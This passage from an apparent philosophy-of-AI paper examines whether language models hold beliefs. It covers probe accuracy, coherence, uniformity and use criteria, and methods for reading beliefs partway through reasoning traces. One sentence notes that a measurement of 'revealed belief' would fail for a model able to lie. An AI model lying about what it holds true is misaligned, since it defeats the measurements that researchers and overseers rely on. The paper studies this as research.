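Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that researchers should look for beliefs inside the model. Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but it is unclear whether a language model cares about winning. On the other hand, researchers can inspect and alter a model's activations far more easily than a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal marker that tags claims as true or false, and they propose four criteria for calling it a belief:

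- **Accuracy:** the marker is usually right about claims where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it is roughly consistent across rewordings, negations and logical combinations of claims.
- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in a way appropriate to belief, when deciding what to write.

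Each criterion is a matter of degree. The more fully a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

These criteria grew out of Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier objections to probes. One set of probes classified simple factual statements correctly more than 80% of the time. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently learned something that coincided with truth in the original data. More data would not necessarily solve this, because in any set of settled facts, "true" nearly coincides with "easy to verify online" and "accepted by scientists".

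A second kind of probe was trained to find coherence, without labels showing which statements were true. It was also fragile. Many properties other than belief are coherent, including the property of being believed by most people in the West. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that neither accuracy nor coherence is enough by itself.

The table compares the main experiments on interrupted traces with the four criteria.

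| Reading | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Often measured, but depends on the suffix | Wording can have a large effect | Suits most questions, but the suffix varies with the format | Needs a separate intervention |
| Resampled answers | Often measured, but includes later reasoning | Few comparisons across related questions | Same procedure for any question | Shows the influence of the text only |
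| Probe | Usually a match with the final answer rather than the truth | Few comparisons across related questions | Partial transfer between sets of questions | Needs a separate intervention |
| Patching or steering | Often needs the correct answer in advance | Few comparisons across related questions | Shared directions helped mainly with arithmetic | Direct tests, with mixed results |

Forced and resampled answers are behaviour, so at most they can meet behavioural versions of these criteria. They could still help validate an internal marker that researchers found another way.

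Accuracy is difficult to apply partway through a trace because Herrmann and Levinstein restrict it to claims that the model ought to know, such as common facts. Researchers want to find out whether the model ought to know that the answer is 408 after writing "17 × 20 = 340", so they can't assume that it should.

Checking that probabilities add up is not enough to test coherence, because researchers calculate F and R so that each sums to 1 across the possible answers. A better test would compare related claims. Ward and colleagues ask a model whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings, and check that it accepts the third claim if it accepts the first two. At a prefix of our example, an experimenter could ask whether 17 × 20 is 340, whether 17 × 4 is 68, and whether 17 × 24 is 408. A model could fail such a test because it lacks the belief or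 because it has not yet drawn the conclusion at that prefix.

The best evidence on uniformity comes from Boppana and colleagues, whose probes still worked to some extent when moved from general exam questions to harder science questions. But the questions in both sets had four options, so the probes may have learned to recognise an option letter. Mehrafarin and Konstas found less uniformity, since the directions that worked best in their experiments differed from question to question.

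The use criterion is the hardest to establish, because a belief should affect more than the final answer. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine pushing a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain instead of an umbrella, it was probably using that representation. For a belief that the answer is 408, researchers might test whether altering the representation changes when the model stops calculating, what it checks and what it tells the user. Cox and colleagues changed a model's answers by steering it, but they may only have made it more likely to write "yes" or "no".

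The probes that Herrmann and Levinstein discuss also differ from those in most studies of reasoning traces. Their probes read activations after the model has processed a complete statement, and estimate whether the model takes it to be true. An answer probe reads an ongoing trace and predicts which answer the model will give. Using Herrmann and Levinstein's kind of probe to test for 408 would require adding "17 × 24 = 408" to the text, and the model might work out whether the equation was true only because it had read it. The electro-fink problem therefore applies to some probes as well as to forced answers.

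The criteria also don't define precisely how a belief at one moment should relate to a belief at the next. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that some beliefs should stay stable within a single run, but leave the question open. Researchers studying reasoning traces need to answer it before they can treat a change between two cuts as evidence against belief.

### Do any of a model's states aim at truth?

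Carrying information is not enough for belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that tracks in the snow carry information about passing animals, but the snow doesn't believe anything. Even a representation may not be a belief, because truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for every representation. For example, someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is mistaken, but someone who only imagines it is not.

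A model trained only to predict text may have no internal state whose purpose includes being true. Its states serve their purpose if they help predict the next token, and a false representation could do that as well as a true one. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models generally lack beliefs, even if they represent the world. If developers then reward the model for being truthful, truth may become part of its states' purpose. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that this argument is weakened by the fact that human raters reward what they think is true, whether or not it is.

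Herrmann and Levinstein's account is less demanding. They argue that a system's training goal doesn't determine how it achieves that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but we still track the truth about many things because doing so helps us reproduce. A text predictor with an accurate, widely used marker for truth could therefore meet their criteria. On Hofweber and colleagues' view, the marker might still lack the standard that makes something a belief.

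Reasoning models raise a further difficulty. Developers often train them by rewarding correct final answers, which gives the final answer a fairly clear connection to truth, but the connection is less clear for a state in the middle of a trace. A wrong guess that leads the model to make a useful check, and so to reach a true answer, may have served its function even though it was false. On this view, the final answer could express a belief while many earlier states were only steps towards one.

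Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim p. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree, A(p), and disagree, D(p). The strength of the belief is

A(p) / (A(p) + D(p)).

If a model has a 60% chance of agreeing, 20% of disagreeing and 20% of avoiding the question, the result is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, because avoided questions are left out. This is close to a forced answer, although the model chooses its own words. It has the same weakness partway through a trace, because naming 408 in the question gives the model a candidate to check. Hofweber and colleagues call the result "revealed belief" and say the method would not work for a model that can lie.

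They also interpret inconsistency differently from Herrmann and Levinstein. A person with contradictory beliefs can be irrational because standards of rationality apply to people, unlike toasters. If those standards also apply to a model, contradictory answers may show that its beliefs are irrational, not that it has none. For Herrmann and Levinstein, enough incoherence makes the word "belief" less useful. So philosophers could disagree about whether a model has a belief even when measurement error can't explain why two readings conflict.

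### Dropping the word

One response is to stop talking about belief and report only the measurements. A study could state that the model gave 408 in 30% of forced answers and 95% of continuations, that a probe for the final answer favoured 408, and that a particular patch changed the result to 578. These statements don't contradict each other, and none of them requires a theory of belief. They are enough for many practical purposes, such as deciding when to stop a model early.

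This position resembles two views in philosophy. Eliminativists expect scientists to abandon the concept of belief once the science of the mind matures, as chemists abandoned phlogiston. Instrumentalists take a milder view and treat talk of beliefs as a useful tool. The encyclopedia compares beliefs on one version of instrumentalism to the equator, which is not a physical stripe around the Earth but still lets us say true things about where countries are. A researcher could likewise use "belief" as shorthand for a pattern in the readings without expecting to find a single object inside the network.

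Reporting only the measurements, though, gives no reason to expect a result from one method to hold for another. If a forced answer is just a response to one suffix, we can infer little from it about what the model will do with a different suffix, or when it has to act on the answer. People who call a glass fragile expect it to break if someone strikes it, drops it or steps on it, because they assume that something about the glass would help cause it to break in each case. Similarly, talk of belief would be justified if one internal state helped to cause several different readings.

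Agreement between readings does not establish such a state, because the shared text alone could produce that agreement. Smolin and Wilder's results did not establish one for the same reason. Repeating the measurements at one prefix would not help, because the activations would be the same each time. Researchers have to change the internal state while keeping the text fixed.

Suppose an experimenter altered a model's representation of 408 so that it stood for 418. If a shared state produced the readings, the forced answer and the resampled answers should shift, and so should the model's replies to related questions, for example from "even and divisible by 17" to "even but not divisible by 17". A probe trained beforehand should also detect the change in later activations that the experimenter had not altered directly. If only the next number the model wrote changed, the altered state probably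 only helped produce that number. Han and colleagues' state swap came close to this second result.

A positive result would give representationalists good reason to speak of a belief, but a negative result would not rule out belief on every account. Lewis allows that different fragile things can be fragile for different reasons, and a dispositionalist can likewise accept that several separate mechanisms produce one consistent pattern of behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Dennett would treat that pattern as sufficient for belief.
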